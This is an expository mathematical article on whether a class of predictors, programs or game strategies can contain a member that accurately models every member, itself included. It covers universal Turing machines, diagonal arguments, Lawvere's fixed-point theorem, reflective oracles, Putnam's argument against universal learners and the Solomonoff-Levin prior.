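# Can a class of models contain accurate models of every member, including itself?

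## What it means for a class to contain models of its own members

A *model class* is a set of machines, predictors or strategies that includes both the modeller and the thing it models. Some classes have a member that can model every member, including itself. The best-known example is the class of all computer programs, which contains a universal machine that can run any of them. Other classes, such as the class of all programs that always finish with an answer, provably have no such member. The question of what separates the two kinds of class arose in the theory of computation in the 1930s, and later in the theory of prediction and in game theory, where players form beliefs about opponents who are forming beliefs about them. It also bears on whether an AI system can judge another system that is as capable as it is.

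### Matching pennies between two programs

In matching pennies, two players choose heads or tails at the same time. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second player wins it if they differ. The first number in each cell of the table is the first player's winnings.

| | Second plays heads | Second plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **First plays heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **First plays tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

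In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) consider two deterministic programs that play this game with unlimited computing power, each with access to the other's source code. (A theorem of Kleene's shows how to write such a pair.) A deterministic program does the same thing every time it starts from the same state, so each program's move is fixed, and one would expect the other program to be able to work it out.

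The obvious method, running the opponent's code, leads to a simulation regress when both programs use it. The first program starts a copy of the second, that copy starts a copy of the first, and so on. No copy ever returns an answer, so neither player ever moves.

Suppose both programs had a better way of predicting, and each made the winning reply to a correct prediction. If both play heads, the second program predicted heads and should have played tails. If the first plays heads and the second plays tails, the first predicted tails and should have played tails too. The other two cases are the same with heads and tails swapped. Every pair of definite choices therefore contradicts the assumption that both programs predict correctly and act on their predictions. The argument doesn't depend on how the programs predict, so no better method can avoid the contradiction.

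It is worth keeping these two troubles apart, because the regress is a defect of one procedure and has a cheap repair. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, start from a program for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both do better if both cooperate. With a small probability ε the program cooperates at once. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and cooperates only if the simulated opponent does. When two such programs meet, every level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last, so the chain ends with probability 1, after 99 simulations on average if ε is 0.01. (With three players, each simulating the other two, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, and for small ε the tree may grow forever.)

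The same trick makes the programs halt in matching pennies. Each program chooses at random with probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other and plays the winning reply. But both programs then play heads half the time, as if flipping a coin. Each simulation uses fresh coin flips, so it gives a player one sample of how the opponent might play but no information about the move the opponent is about to make.

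Half and half is also the answer in classical game theory, where it is the game's only Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others. Neither heads nor tails is better against a fair coin, so the prediction "heads with probability one half" stays correct after both players have acted on it. Such a prediction is called a *fixed point*. The only fixed point in matching pennies uses probabilities rather than definite choices.

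Whether one machine can predict another depends on their relative computing power, and hence on which class the two come from. Giving both more power therefore does not solve the problem. A machine with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program will ever finish, can predict ordinary programs. But as Fallenstein and colleagues point out, it cannot in general predict another machine with the same device. *New paper* (2016), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extends this argument to agents in the real world, where two agents with similar resources cannot perfectly predict each other in every case.

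### The question, and three standards of accuracy

A *Turing machine* is an idealised computer with a finite list of instructions and an unlimited tape to read and write on. For every algorithm, some Turing machine computes the same thing. A machine may run forever on some inputs. Each machine has a finite description, so the class of Turing machines is *countable*, meaning that its members can be put in a numbered list. A *probabilistic Turing machine* can also flip coins, so each possible output has some probability for a given input.

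The output probabilities of such a machine serve as a forecast of the next symbol when its input is the symbols seen so far, and as a randomised choice of move when its input is the history of a game. The same kind of object can therefore be the forecaster, the process it forecasts, or a player, which lets a single theory cover all three. The probability ν(x) that the predictor ν assigns to a sequence x is the product of the probabilities it gives each symbol of x after seeing the symbols before it.

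Does a countable class of predictors or strategies have a member that accurately models every member, including itself? Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, ask a version of this question about players who each believe that the others' strategies come from a countable class. The question is whether probabilities can be assigned to the strategies in the class so that each player's optimal strategy is also in the class. The answer to both questions depends on what counts as accurate, and the literature uses at least three standards.

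The most demanding standard is *exact simulation*. A member of the class meets it if, given any member's number and an input, it produces the same output as that member, or the same output probabilities if that member flips coins. It needs the number or, equivalently, the source code, which the programs in matching pennies had.

*Dominance* requires only the ability to learn from what happens, not source code. A predictor U dominates ν if there is a constant c greater than 0 such that U(x) ≥ c·ν(x) for every finite sequence x. The constant may depend on ν but not on x. The probability U assigns to a sequence is therefore always at least a fixed fraction of the probability ν assigns, however long the sequence grows.

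The weakest standard requires only that a player's best response to the prediction have nearly as high a payoff as the best response to the truth. An example in Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that a predictor can meet this standard without dominating the source. The source emits 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise, while the predictor always puts the probability of a 1 at 1/4. The predictor does not dominate the source, but the best guess for the next symbol is 0 under either probability, so the wrong model leads to exactly as many mistakes as the right one. A small error that does change the choice lowers the payoff only slightly. If an opponent in matching pennies plays heads 51 per cent of the time and the first player believes the figure is 49, the first player chooses tails and wins 49 per cent of rounds instead of 51.

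### What a prior weight buys

Most of the theory relies on dominance rather than the other two, because there is a simple way to achieve it. The method starts with a *prior*, a list of positive weights w(1), w(2), … for the members of the class, adding up to 1. The class must be countable, because no prior can give positive weight to every member of an uncountable set. Wyeth and colleagues mention the class of all strategies. In any nontrivial infinite game, this class is uncountable and has no dominating member, so there is usually no useful prior over it, even though it seems to contain every best response one could want.

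The *Bayesian mixture* ξ is the weighted average of all the members:

ξ(x) = w(1)·ν₁(x) + w(2)·ν₂(x) + …

The mixture forecasts the next symbol by averaging its members' forecasts according to their current weights. After each symbol, it multiplies every member's weight by the probability that member gave the symbol, then rescales the weights. Weight therefore shifts toward members that forecast well.

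No term in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least as large as any single term: ξ(x) ≥ w(i)·νᵢ(x). That is dominance, with the prior weight as the constant. To see what it is worth, score forecasts by *log loss*. A forecaster who gave probability p to the symbol that came up pays −log₂ p bits, which is nothing for a correct certainty and 1 bit for a fifty-fifty forecast. Since probabilities multiply along a sequence, losses add, and the total loss of ν on x is −log₂ ν(x). Hence

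loss of ξ − loss of νᵢ = log₂ (νᵢ(x) / ξ(x)) ≤ −log₂ w(i).

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the proof in this form. The bound holds on every sequence, whatever produced it. A member with a prior weight of 1/1000 can beat the mixture by a total of at most 9.97 bits, however long the sequence, which is about a hundred-thousandth of a bit per symbol over a million symbols. The predictor that assigns probability 1/4 where the true probability is 1/3 fails to dominate because its loss keeps growing, by about 25 extra bits per thousand symbols on average.

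Leike's thesis bounds the mixture's errors when one member of the class predicts every symbol with certainty and is always right. Each time the mixture's most probable symbol is wrong, the mixture has given the true symbol a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least 1 bit. With its total loss capped at 9.97 bits, it can make at most nine wrong predictions over the whole sequence.

*Realizability* is the assumption that the class contains the source of the data. Nothing so far has required it, but it gives more than a bound on losses. When it holds, a 1962 theorem of Blackwell and Dubins guarantees that, with probability 1, the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities, both for the next symbol and for the whole future. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues stress in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) that the source need not be stationary, so it may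 keep changing, and that it may contain other learners. Game theorists took up the theorem for that reason, and they say that a prior that meets the condition has a *grain of truth*.

Good forecasts also lead to good choices, at least when the chooser does not influence the sequence. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* (2003) proves that decisions based on the mixture incur only slightly more loss than decisions based on the true distribution. A player whose moves affect what happens next has the further problem that it has no data on moves it has never tried.

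In statistics, realizability is often false (a later section covers the consequences) but rarely contradictory. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that it can be contradictory among players. It gives the example of a map of a road still under construction, whose builders will see the map and build the road differently. No class of maps, however large, contains an accurate one. Matching pennies with definite choices has the same structure.

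### Two kinds of closure

A class has *closure* if it contains whatever is needed to model its members or to respond to them. Modelling them requires a *universal member*, one that simulates every member or, on the weaker standard, dominates every member. To respond to them, the class must contain best responses to beliefs about the class.

A single round of matching pennies shows that a class can contain best responses to its members without containing a model that dominates them all, and the other way around. Suppose the class consists of "heads" and "tails". Whatever a player believes about an opponent from this class, one of the two is a best response. But neither dominates the other, since each gives the other's choice probability zero, and the class doesn't contain their mixture, which is a coin flip. Suppose instead that the class consists of all coins whose probability of heads is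 a fraction from 1/4 to 3/4. The fair coin belongs to this class and dominates every member with a constant of 2/3. But the best response to an opponent who plays heads with probability 3/4 is to play one side with certainty, which no coin in the class does.

The mixture always dominates every member of the class, so a class that contains its own mixture has a universal member. Usually the mixture is not a member. For example, suppose a class consists of coins, and the mixture gives equal weight to one with probability 1/4 of heads and one with probability 3/4. The mixture's first forecast for heads is 1/2. After one head, the weights move to 1/4 and 3/4, and the forecast rises to 5/8. A coin's probability of heads doesn't depend on past flips, so averaging these two simple models produces a more complicated one that is not a coin.

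If only prediction mattered, one could add the mixture to the class by hand, and the enlarged class would have a universal member. This works for any countable class, but it fails when the class is meant to contain everything that machines of a certain power can do. Such a class must also contain every machine that uses the mixture as a component, including one that takes the mixture's forecast and outputs the symbol to which the mixture assigns lower probability. The mixture does not dominate that machine. For the computable predictors, the problem arises even earlier because, as Sterkenburg explains, the mixture over all of them is not computable. The proof is a diagonal argument, which the next section covers.

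Completing a class by adding its missing members is harder when those members are best responses. Meulemans and colleagues consider two players who each hold a prior over the other's possible policies and play optimally against it. Suppose the first player's optimal policy is missing from the class of policies covered by the second player's prior. Adding it with positive weight changes the second player's mixture, which may change the second player's optimal policy to one missing from the first player's class. Adding that policy changes the first player's mixture, and the first player may move to a policy that neither class contains. This process is not guaranteed to stop. The players need a class that is a fixed point of the procedure, one that already contains the policies that are optimal given beliefs about the class.

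Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment. If an agent is more powerful than everything its class models, the class cannot contain a model of that agent. Hutter's *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (2005) identifies an exception, a class of predictors somewhat wider than the computable ones whose mixture is also a member. Wyeth and colleagues construct another, a class of strategies that has both kinds of closure, using a randomising device called a reflective oracle.

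## Universal machines and the diagonal argument

### Running any machine from its description

A Turing machine's instructions form a finite table. Each row tells the machine what to write, which way to move along the tape and which state to enter next when it is in a certain state and reads a certain symbol. The table can be written as a string of symbols, so it can be another machine's input. Turing used this fact in 1936 to design a *universal machine*, U, which takes the number i of a machine and an input x for that machine. U decodes i into a table, keeps a copy of machine i's tape on its own tape, and records machine i's current state and position. It then repeatedly finds the row that applies and makes the change in that row. If machine i stops, U stops with the same output, U(i, x).

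U has a finite table, so it also has a number and can run itself. Given its own number and the pair (i, x), U simulates a copy of U that simulates machine i on x. The outer copy takes more steps than the inner one, but both stop if machine i does. U holds only the rules of the machine it simulates, which fit in a finite string, and not a record of everything the machine will do. It therefore doesn't need to contain an endless series of copies, as a map that included a complete map of itself would. Simulations nest forever only if a simulated program keeps starting new ones, as the two programs in matching pennies did.

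The class of Turing machines therefore has a universal member by the most demanding standard, exact simulation. However, Fallenstein and colleagues quote the game theorist Binmore, who writes that a universal machine can predict the opposing machines perfectly but cannot take part in the game at the same time.

### Functions that always have an answer

A predictor that may never finish is of little use to a player. A function is *total* if it has an output for every input, and *total computable* if a single machine computes all those outputs. Suppose the total computable functions had a universal member, meaning a total computable function f(i, x) such that every total computable function appears as f(i, x) for some fixed i. The table shows how such a list of functions might begin, with the diagonal entries in bold.

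| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(0, x) = 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| f(1, x) = x | 0 | **1** | 2 |
| f(2, x) = x² | 0 | 1 | **4** |
| g(x) = f(x, x) + 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The last row adds 1 to each diagonal entry, so g differs from function 0 at input 0, from function 1 at input 1, and so on down the list. We can compute g by running f on (x, x) and adding 1, and g is total because f is. So g must be on the list, say as number k. But then f(k, k) = g(k) = f(k, k) + 1, which is impossible. This *diagonal argument* shows that the total computable functions have no universal member. Sterkenburg points out that, as a result, no algorithm can list them.

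The proof uses very little about computability, so it also covers smaller classes. One example is a programming language whose loops all fix the number of repetitions before they start. Every program in it halts. An interpreter for the language is easy to write in an ordinary programming language, and it always halts too. But nobody can write the interpreter in the language itself, because adding 1 to its diagonal would again produce a program in the language that differs from every program in the language.

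The argument fails for the class of all Turing machines because their functions may be *partial*, meaning that they have no value for some inputs. Define g(x) = U(x, x) + 1. Some machine k computes g, so U(k, k) = U(k, k) + 1 as before, but neither side has a value, so there is no contradiction. Given its own number, machine k starts a simulation of itself on that number, which starts another, and so on without end, so it never gets to add 1. The same regress stalled the players in matching pennies.

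U has no answer for some inputs, and no algorithm can determine in general which ones. Suppose an algorithm H could always determine whether machine i halts on input x. Then we could use H to compute a function f(i, x) that equals U(i, x) when machine i halts on x and 0 when it doesn't. This f would be total and computable, and every total computable function would be among the functions f(i, ·), which the diagonal argument rules out. So no such H exists, which means the *halting problem* is unsolvable. Running a machine will eventually confirm that it halts, if it does, but can't confirm that it will run forever.

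### Programs that use their own source code

The diagonal argument constructs a function that a supposed universal member gets wrong, but the function looks somewhat artificial. Kleene's *second recursion theorem* turns it into a program designed to make its predictor wrong.

The recursion theorem states that a program can use its own source code as data. More exactly, for any computable procedure t that turns one program into another, some program e behaves exactly as t(e) does. A text can't contain a complete quotation of itself and anything else besides, but a program can construct its own source code by applying an instruction to a quotation of that instruction. Here is an English version: *Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*. Anyone who follows this instruction writes the instruction itself.

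Kleene's proof does the same with machines. For each number i, let s(i) be the program that first runs machine i on the number i, then runs the result as a program on the input s(i) was given. The step from i to s(i) is mechanical, so some machine m computes t(s(i)) from i. Let e be s(m). When e runs, it first runs machine m on the number m, which yields t(s(m)), or t(e), and then runs t(e) on the input e was given.

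This theorem gave the two programs in matching pennies each other's source code. It also yields an opponent for any predictor. Let P be a program that reads the source code of any other program and always returns a prediction, 0 or 1, of that program's output. The opponent obtains its own source code, runs P on it, and outputs the other digit. Since P always halts, so does the opponent, and P is wrong about it. No improvement to P helps, because each new version has an opponent of its own. (Putnam used a similar construction in 1963 against universal methods of predicting sequences, which the next section takes up.)

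The construction works only if the opponent can run P. If P uses a device that the opponent lacks, the opponent can't find out what P predicts, and the proof fails.

### A halting oracle moves the problem up a level

Giving the predictor a halting oracle makes it powerful enough to compute the repaired function f from above, which returns U(i, x) when machine i halts on x and 0 when it doesn't. This function models every total computable function and always returns a value. But it doesn't belong to the class it models, because ordinary machines can't compute it.

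Machines with the oracle also have finite tables, so they too can be numbered, and one of them is universal. The oracle answers questions only about ordinary machines, and some machines with the oracle never halt. If one of them could determine which machines with the oracle halt, the proof of the last two sections would apply word for word, with "machine" now meaning "machine with the oracle", and produce the same contradiction. A stronger oracle can determine which of these machines halt, but the machines that have the stronger oracle form a third class, and none of them can determine which machines in that class halt.

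Sterkenburg makes the corresponding point about predictors, that no class in this series, which logicians call the arithmetical hierarchy, contains a universal predictor for that class. A higher class can contain reliable models of everything in a lower one, but this helps only an observer that is more powerful than what it observes.

### Lawvere's theorem

In every proof so far, a member of the class takes the model's answer about that member and changes it. In 1969 the mathematician William Lawvere found the general form of the argument.

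Let A be a class and B a set of possible answers, and let f(a, x) be the answer that member a gives when its input is a description of member x. Suppose that for every function from A to B, some member of A computes it. By *Lawvere's fixed-point theorem*, every function h from B to B then has a fixed point, an answer b with h(b) = b.

*The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2024) gives a one-line proof. The function that maps each x to h(f(x, x)) goes from A to B, so some member a computes it, meaning that f(a, x) = h(f(x, x)) for every x. Setting x = a gives f(a, a) = h(f(a, a)), so f(a, a) is a fixed point of h.

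"Every function" here means every function that the setting allows, such as every computable or every continuous function. Lawvere stated the theorem for *cartesian closed categories*, roughly, settings in which the functions between two objects form an object of the same kind.

The theorem implies that if some allowed way of changing answers changes every one of them, no class can represent all functions from itself to those answers. For example, adding 1 changes every number, and swapping yes and no changes both. The entry *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* in nLab, an online reference work on category theory, lists three famous results whose proofs have this form: the halting theorem, Cantor's theorem that no list contains every set of whole numbers, and Gödel's theorem that arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor refute.

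The theorem also helps classify the ways a class can avoid the diagonal argument. The class can have answers that no allowed function changes, or it can leave out the function that the proof builds. The table lists four of these ways and what happens in each to a *contrarian* program, which looks up the prediction about itself and does something else.

| Escape | What happens to the contrarian program | Cost |
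|---|---|---|
| Add "undefined" to the answers | It runs forever | No general way to tell which questions have answers |
| Allow probabilities | It does each of two things half the time | The model gives odds, and functions that jump cause trouble |
| Restrict the questions | Nobody can write it within the rules | The model covers less |
| Climb a hierarchy | It belongs to a higher class than the one modelled | No class has a reliable model of itself |

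Allowing "undefined" as an answer gives every computable way of changing answers a fixed point, so Lawvere's theorem no longer rules out a universal member. A program that must wait for an answer before changing it will run forever if there is none, so "undefined" is a fixed point of the function it computes. A program that doesn't wait gives the same output whatever the answer is, and that output is its fixed point.

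Allowing probabilities does not by itself guarantee a fixed point. Replacing a probability p by 1 − p leaves one half unchanged, which is why the coin flip settles matching pennies. But the rule "play heads for certain if p is below one half, and tails for certain otherwise", where p is the predicted probability of heads, has no fixed point, because its output is always 0 or 1 and it maps each of those to the other. Something must also rule out the sudden jump at one half. One way is to require that functions be continuous, since a theorem of Brouwer's guarantees a fixed point for every continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself. Another, used by reflective oracles, is to let the answer at the jump be random.

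### An interpreter in a language where every program halts

Brown and Palsberg's *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (2016) gives an example of the third escape. It presents an interpreter for System Fω, a language whose programs all halt, written in System Fω itself. This surprised computer scientists because the diagonal argument had seemed to show that no such language could contain its own interpreter, a limit Brown and Palsberg called the normalization barrier.

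Every expression in the language Fω has a type, such as "number" or "function from numbers to numbers", and a checker rejects any program that applies a function to an input of the wrong type. Every program that passes the checker halts. In Brown and Palsberg's scheme, the description of a program also has a type, which depends on the type of the program it describes. The interpreter takes a description of a program of type T and returns a result of type T.

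A contrarian program has to take a description x, interpret it as a function and give that function x as input. So x must both describe a function and have the type of that function's input, which the type checker doesn't allow. This obstacle doesn't arise in the classical argument, because every description is a number and any number can be the input to any program.

How much this achieves depends on the meaning of "interpreter". Brown and Palsberg require that the interpreter, applied to the description of any program, return something equal to that program. This requirement is weak on its own, because a function that returns its input unchanged would satisfy it if each program counted as its own description. Brown and Palsberg's descriptions are more useful than that, since other Fω programs can work on them, for example to rewrite the described program in a different style. But the step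 from a program to its description takes place outside the language. The diagonal argument also still holds for ordinary numerical codes, so no Fω program can take the code of an arbitrary Fω function on numbers, together with an input, and return the output. A contrarian player needs this ability to treat its own code as ordinary data, so a typed interpreter does not provide a model of an opponent who has it.

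### The converse Lawvere problem

Lawvere's theorem states that if a class can represent every function from itself to a set of answers, then every function from the set of answers to itself has a fixed point. It doesn't guarantee that such a class exists whenever those fixed points do. Garrabrant's *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017) asks whether one exists when the answers are probabilities and the functions are continuous. This would require a space X of agents, with some notion of which agents are close to each other, and a continuous map from X onto the set of all continuous functions from X to [0, 1].

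Each agent in X observes one other agent and then takes one of two actions, with a probability that depends on what it observes. The map assigns each agent its policy. It should be continuous, so that similar agents have similar policies, and every continuous policy should belong to some agent. Finding an X with such a map became known as the *converse Lawvere problem*.

*The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem* (Garrabrant, 2017) gives a stronger version that adds a counterpart of Kleene's theorem. It requires that, for every continuous way of assigning policies to agents, some agent already has the policy assigned to it. Such a space would contain a FairBot, which cooperates with every opponent in the prisoner's dilemma with the same probability that the opponent cooperates with it. It would also contain an UnfairBot, which cooperates with 1 minus that probability. When the two play each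 other, each cooperates half the time, which avoids the paradox that would arise if each had to cooperate or defect with certainty.

The usual diagonal argument can't settle the question, because every continuous function from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point. This doesn't make a positive answer likely, since fixed points are necessary for a universal member but not sufficient. Trimble's *Cantor's theorem for posets* proves a negative answer in a similar case, where the possible values are 0 and 1, with 0 below 1, and functions must preserve order. This rules out swapping 0 and 1, so every allowed function from the two values to themselves has a fixed point. Still, no ordered class can represent all the order-preserving functions from itself to these values.

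Several partial results limit what a positive answer could look like. If the answers form a circle instead of an interval, no such space exists, because a rotation moves every point. It is also impossible for each policy to belong to exactly one agent if similar policies always belong to similar agents. Sam Eisenstat showed that one could then choose a fixed point for every continuous function so that the choice varies continuously with the function, but a small change in a function can make its only fixed point jump. David Simmons ruled out locally compact Polish spaces, a large family of well-behaved spaces, in the discussion of *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*.

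Simmons also ruled out every space with a notion of distance if the functions must be *uniformly* continuous, meaning that for a given precision in the output, a single degree of precision in the input suffices everywhere. Whatever precision the map from agents to policies works with, some policy needs more. A counting argument in the same discussion illustrates the gap. If agents are described by strings of bits, and each policy gives a yes or no after reading the first n bits of the other agent's description, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible policies, so telling them apart takes at least 2ⁿ bits. For n = 20, an agent that reads only 20 bits of its opponent's description may need a description of more than a million bits.

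McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, gives a general proof that no such space exists, but the proof has a gap. It requires a weak system of arithmetic in which some continuous function from [0, 1] to itself has no fixed point, and it relies on a theorem of Stephen Simpson's to provide one. That theorem is about the square and higher-dimensional shapes. On the interval, the intermediate value theorem gives a fixed point even in the weak system, so the original question is still open. McCallum also describes a set of agents with two notions of closeness, for which a weaker form of the property is supposed to hold. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) points out that this construction requires a further condition, which a continuous map onto the policies doesn't guarantee.

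Bauer and Hanson construct a *topos*, a mathematical universe with its own logic, in which the answer is yes. The whole numbers can serve as the agents there. Each number stands for a function from the whole numbers to [0, 1], and every such function in the topos has a number. Brouwer's theorem then follows directly from Lawvere's, a connection that Garrabrant had hoped to find among ordinary spaces.

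The construction starts from a sequence μ of real numbers between 0 and 1 and uses programs that can look up the binary digits of every number in the sequence. Some numbers have two binary expansions; for example, one half is both 0.1000… and 0.0111…. A program qualifies if it computes a number between 0 and 1 and gets the same number whichever expansions it is given. Joseph Miller proved that μ can be chosen so that, whenever program n qualifies, the nth entry μ(n) is the number that program n computes.

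A program built to contradict its own entry shows why this is consistent. By Kleene's theorem, a program can use its own number n. Suppose it reads the first binary digit of μ(n), then outputs 0 if the digit is 1, and 1 if the digit is 0. If μ(n) were above one half, its first digit would be 1 in any expansion. The program would then qualify and compute 0, so μ(n) would have to be 0, a contradiction. If μ(n) were below one half, the program would qualify and compute 1, so μ(n) would have to be 1, also a contradiction. So μ(n) is exactly one half. The output then depends on which expansion of one half the program receives, so the program doesn't qualify. A program that computes 1 − μ(n) does qualify, and its entry is also one half.

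The drawback is a weaker logic. In this universe, it is false that any two real numbers are either equal or unequal, and no function on the real numbers has a jump. But the best response in matching pennies jumps when the opponent's probability of heads passes one half. A comment on Garrabrant's original post describes the same difficulty for continuous agents, which can't play perfect matching pennies. In both settings, a class that could represent all its own policies would still lack some of the best responses to them.

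## Predictors that learn every pattern in their class

The opponent in the last section defeated a predictor that reads source code by running the predictor on the opponent's own code. A program can defeat a predictor that learns from data in much the same way. In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam used this fact to argue that no machine can learn every pattern.

### Putnam's argument against Carnap

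Putnam was criticizing the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, who sought a formula for how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Putnam argued that if there were one correct formula, a computer that applied it would be the cleverest possible learning machine. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg (2018) presents the argument as a conflict between two conditions. First, if the data follow a computable pattern, the predictor's probability for the correct next symbol must eventually rise above one half and stay there. Second, the predictor must be computable.

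No predictor meets both conditions. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence one bit at a time. Each bit is 0 if the predictor, given the earlier bits, assigns a probability above one half to 1, and is 1 otherwise. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, and the predictor never assigns the correct bit a probability above one half.

If k of the first n bits are ones, Laplace's rule, a simple predictor from the eighteenth century, gives the next bit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being a 1.

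| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Next bit | Probability of that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

The sequence alternates forever, but Laplace's rule never learns the pattern. It gives these six bits a probability of 1/140, which is worse than the 1/64 of a fair coin. Mixing the rule half and half with a predictor that always predicts 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on would fix this, but the construction then produces a new sequence, beginning 0, 1, 1, 0. The first bit rules out the added predictor, so from then on the mixture makes the same predictions as Laplace's rule.

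Carnap replied that only "laws of finite span" matter, in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. He thought no physicist would take seriously a law about what happens at the prime-numbered positions. This reply doesn't defend Laplace's rule, since alternation has a span of one. It could defend a predictor that learns all laws of finite span, because the sequence that defeats such a predictor can't follow such a law. Putnam answered that scientists can discover the law about prime numbers, so an adequate account of their methods must allow for its discovery.

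Putnam also thought that scientists escape his argument, because they consider hypotheses as people propose them and accept the earliest one that fits all the data so far. If somebody proposes the true hypothesis, this method eventually settles on it. Sterkenburg objects that this is a framework for prediction and not yet a definite method. Once a computable rule determines which hypotheses are proposed and in what order, the method is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction defeats it too.

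Accepting the first hypothesis that fits is also a slow way to learn. *Universal Learning Theory* (Hutter, 2011) compares it with a weighted vote among all the hypotheses that still fit. If the true hypothesis is number m on the list, the first method can make m − 1 errors, while the vote's errors grow only with the logarithm of m. For example, if the sequence is binary, the true hypothesis is the millionth, and hypothesis i has weight 1/(i + 1)², the first method makes at most 999,999 errors and the vote at most 39.

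Putnam's argument does not rule out a computable predictor that learns every pattern in a smaller class. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) constructs one for the *primitive recursive* predictors, which can be written in the last section's language of fixed loops. They therefore always halt, and an algorithm can list them. Leshem's predictor is a weighted vote that admits program number e at step e(e + 1)/2, so it consults only finitely many programs at each step. On every binary sequence, its long-run expected error rate is no higher than that of any program in the class.

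The vote can't be primitive recursive. If it were, the sequence that Putnam's construction builds against it would be too. Some program in the class would then predict that sequence perfectly, while the vote would have an error rate of at least one half. Leshem also constructs a computable sequence on which every primitive recursive predictor does no better than a coin flip in the long run, while the error rate of a version of the vote falls to zero. The same method works for any class of predictors that always halt, if an algorithm can list the class and run its members. The class of all computable predictors doesn't qualify, because no algorithm can list it.

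### Levels of computability

A predictor that learns every computable pattern therefore cannot be fully computable itself. The table shows four levels of computability for real-valued functions. Each level includes the ones above it.

| Level | What some machine can do for every input |
|---|---|
| Computable | Print the exact value as a fraction and stop |
| Estimable | Given any margin of error, print a value within that margin and stop |
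| Lower semicomputable | Print guesses that never fall and that converge to the value |
| Limit-computable | Print guesses that converge to the value but may rise and fall |

Many authors call the table's estimable functions "computable". The halting problem provides examples of the last two levels. Let f(i) be 1 if machine i halts and 0 otherwise. An algorithm can guess 0 while machine i runs and switch to 1 if the machine halts, so f is lower semicomputable. It isn't estimable, because estimating f(i) to within 0.1 would solve the halting problem. Now let g(i, j) be 1 if exactly one of machines i and j halts, and 0 otherwise. The guess starts at 0, rises to 1 if one machine halts, and falls back to 0 if the other halts too. So g is limit-computable but not lower semicomputable.

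Probabilities need a similar loosening. A *measure* μ gives the empty sequence probability 1 and divides the probability of each sequence x between its two continuations, so that μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x). A *semimeasure* ν may lose some probability on the way:

ν(empty) ≤ 1 and ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x).

The shortfall is the probability that the machine that defines ν prints x and then nothing more. Consider a machine that prints a 1 and then waits for machine i to halt before printing a second 1. Then ν(1) is 1, and ν(11) is 1 if machine i halts and 0 if it doesn't.

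The probabilities that a measure gives to all sequences of a given length add up to 1, so lower bounds on all but one of them yield an upper bound on the last. Every lower semicomputable measure is therefore estimable, and Putnam's argument applies to estimable predictors with only a small change. So the third level adds only semimeasures whose probabilities add up to less than 1 for some length.

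### A mixture that belongs to its own class

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed several universal predictors, including the Bayesian mixture of all computable measures. No algorithm can list these measures either. Around 1970 Leonid Levin solved this problem by enlarging the class to include all lower semicomputable semimeasures.

The list comes from a kind of Turing machine called a monotone machine, which reads coin flips from one tape and writes symbols on another, and can't erase what it has written. For such a machine T, let ν(x) be the probability that its output begins with x. The function ν is a semimeasure, since no output can begin with both x0 and x1. It is also lower semicomputable, because an algorithm can approximate it from below. The algorithm runs T on all finite strings of coin flips in parallel, and whenever T prints x after reading exactly ℓ flips, it adds 2^(−ℓ) to a running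 total. The total never falls, and it converges to ν(x).

Conversely, every lower semicomputable semimeasure comes from some monotone machine, as Sterkenburg explains. A list of all monotone machines therefore also lists all these semimeasures, with repetitions. Some of the machines stop printing, and no algorithm can identify them all, but they can stay on the list.

The mixture ξ(x) = w(1)·ν₁(x) + w(2)·ν₂(x) + …, with computable weights, is lower semicomputable. To approximate it at stage s, we run the first s machines for s steps each and add up the weighted lower bounds found so far. This sum never decreases as s grows, and it converges to ξ(x). The mixture is also a semimeasure, because it is a weighted average of semimeasures. It is therefore on the list, and it dominates everything on the list, including itself.

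Another way to get such a mixture is to feed coin flips to a universal monotone machine. Let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with x. With some fixed probability, the first flips spell out the description of machine i, and the remaining flips are machine i's input. M is therefore a mixture of all the machines on the list, and machines with short descriptions have more weight. M is known as the *Solomonoff-Levin prior*.

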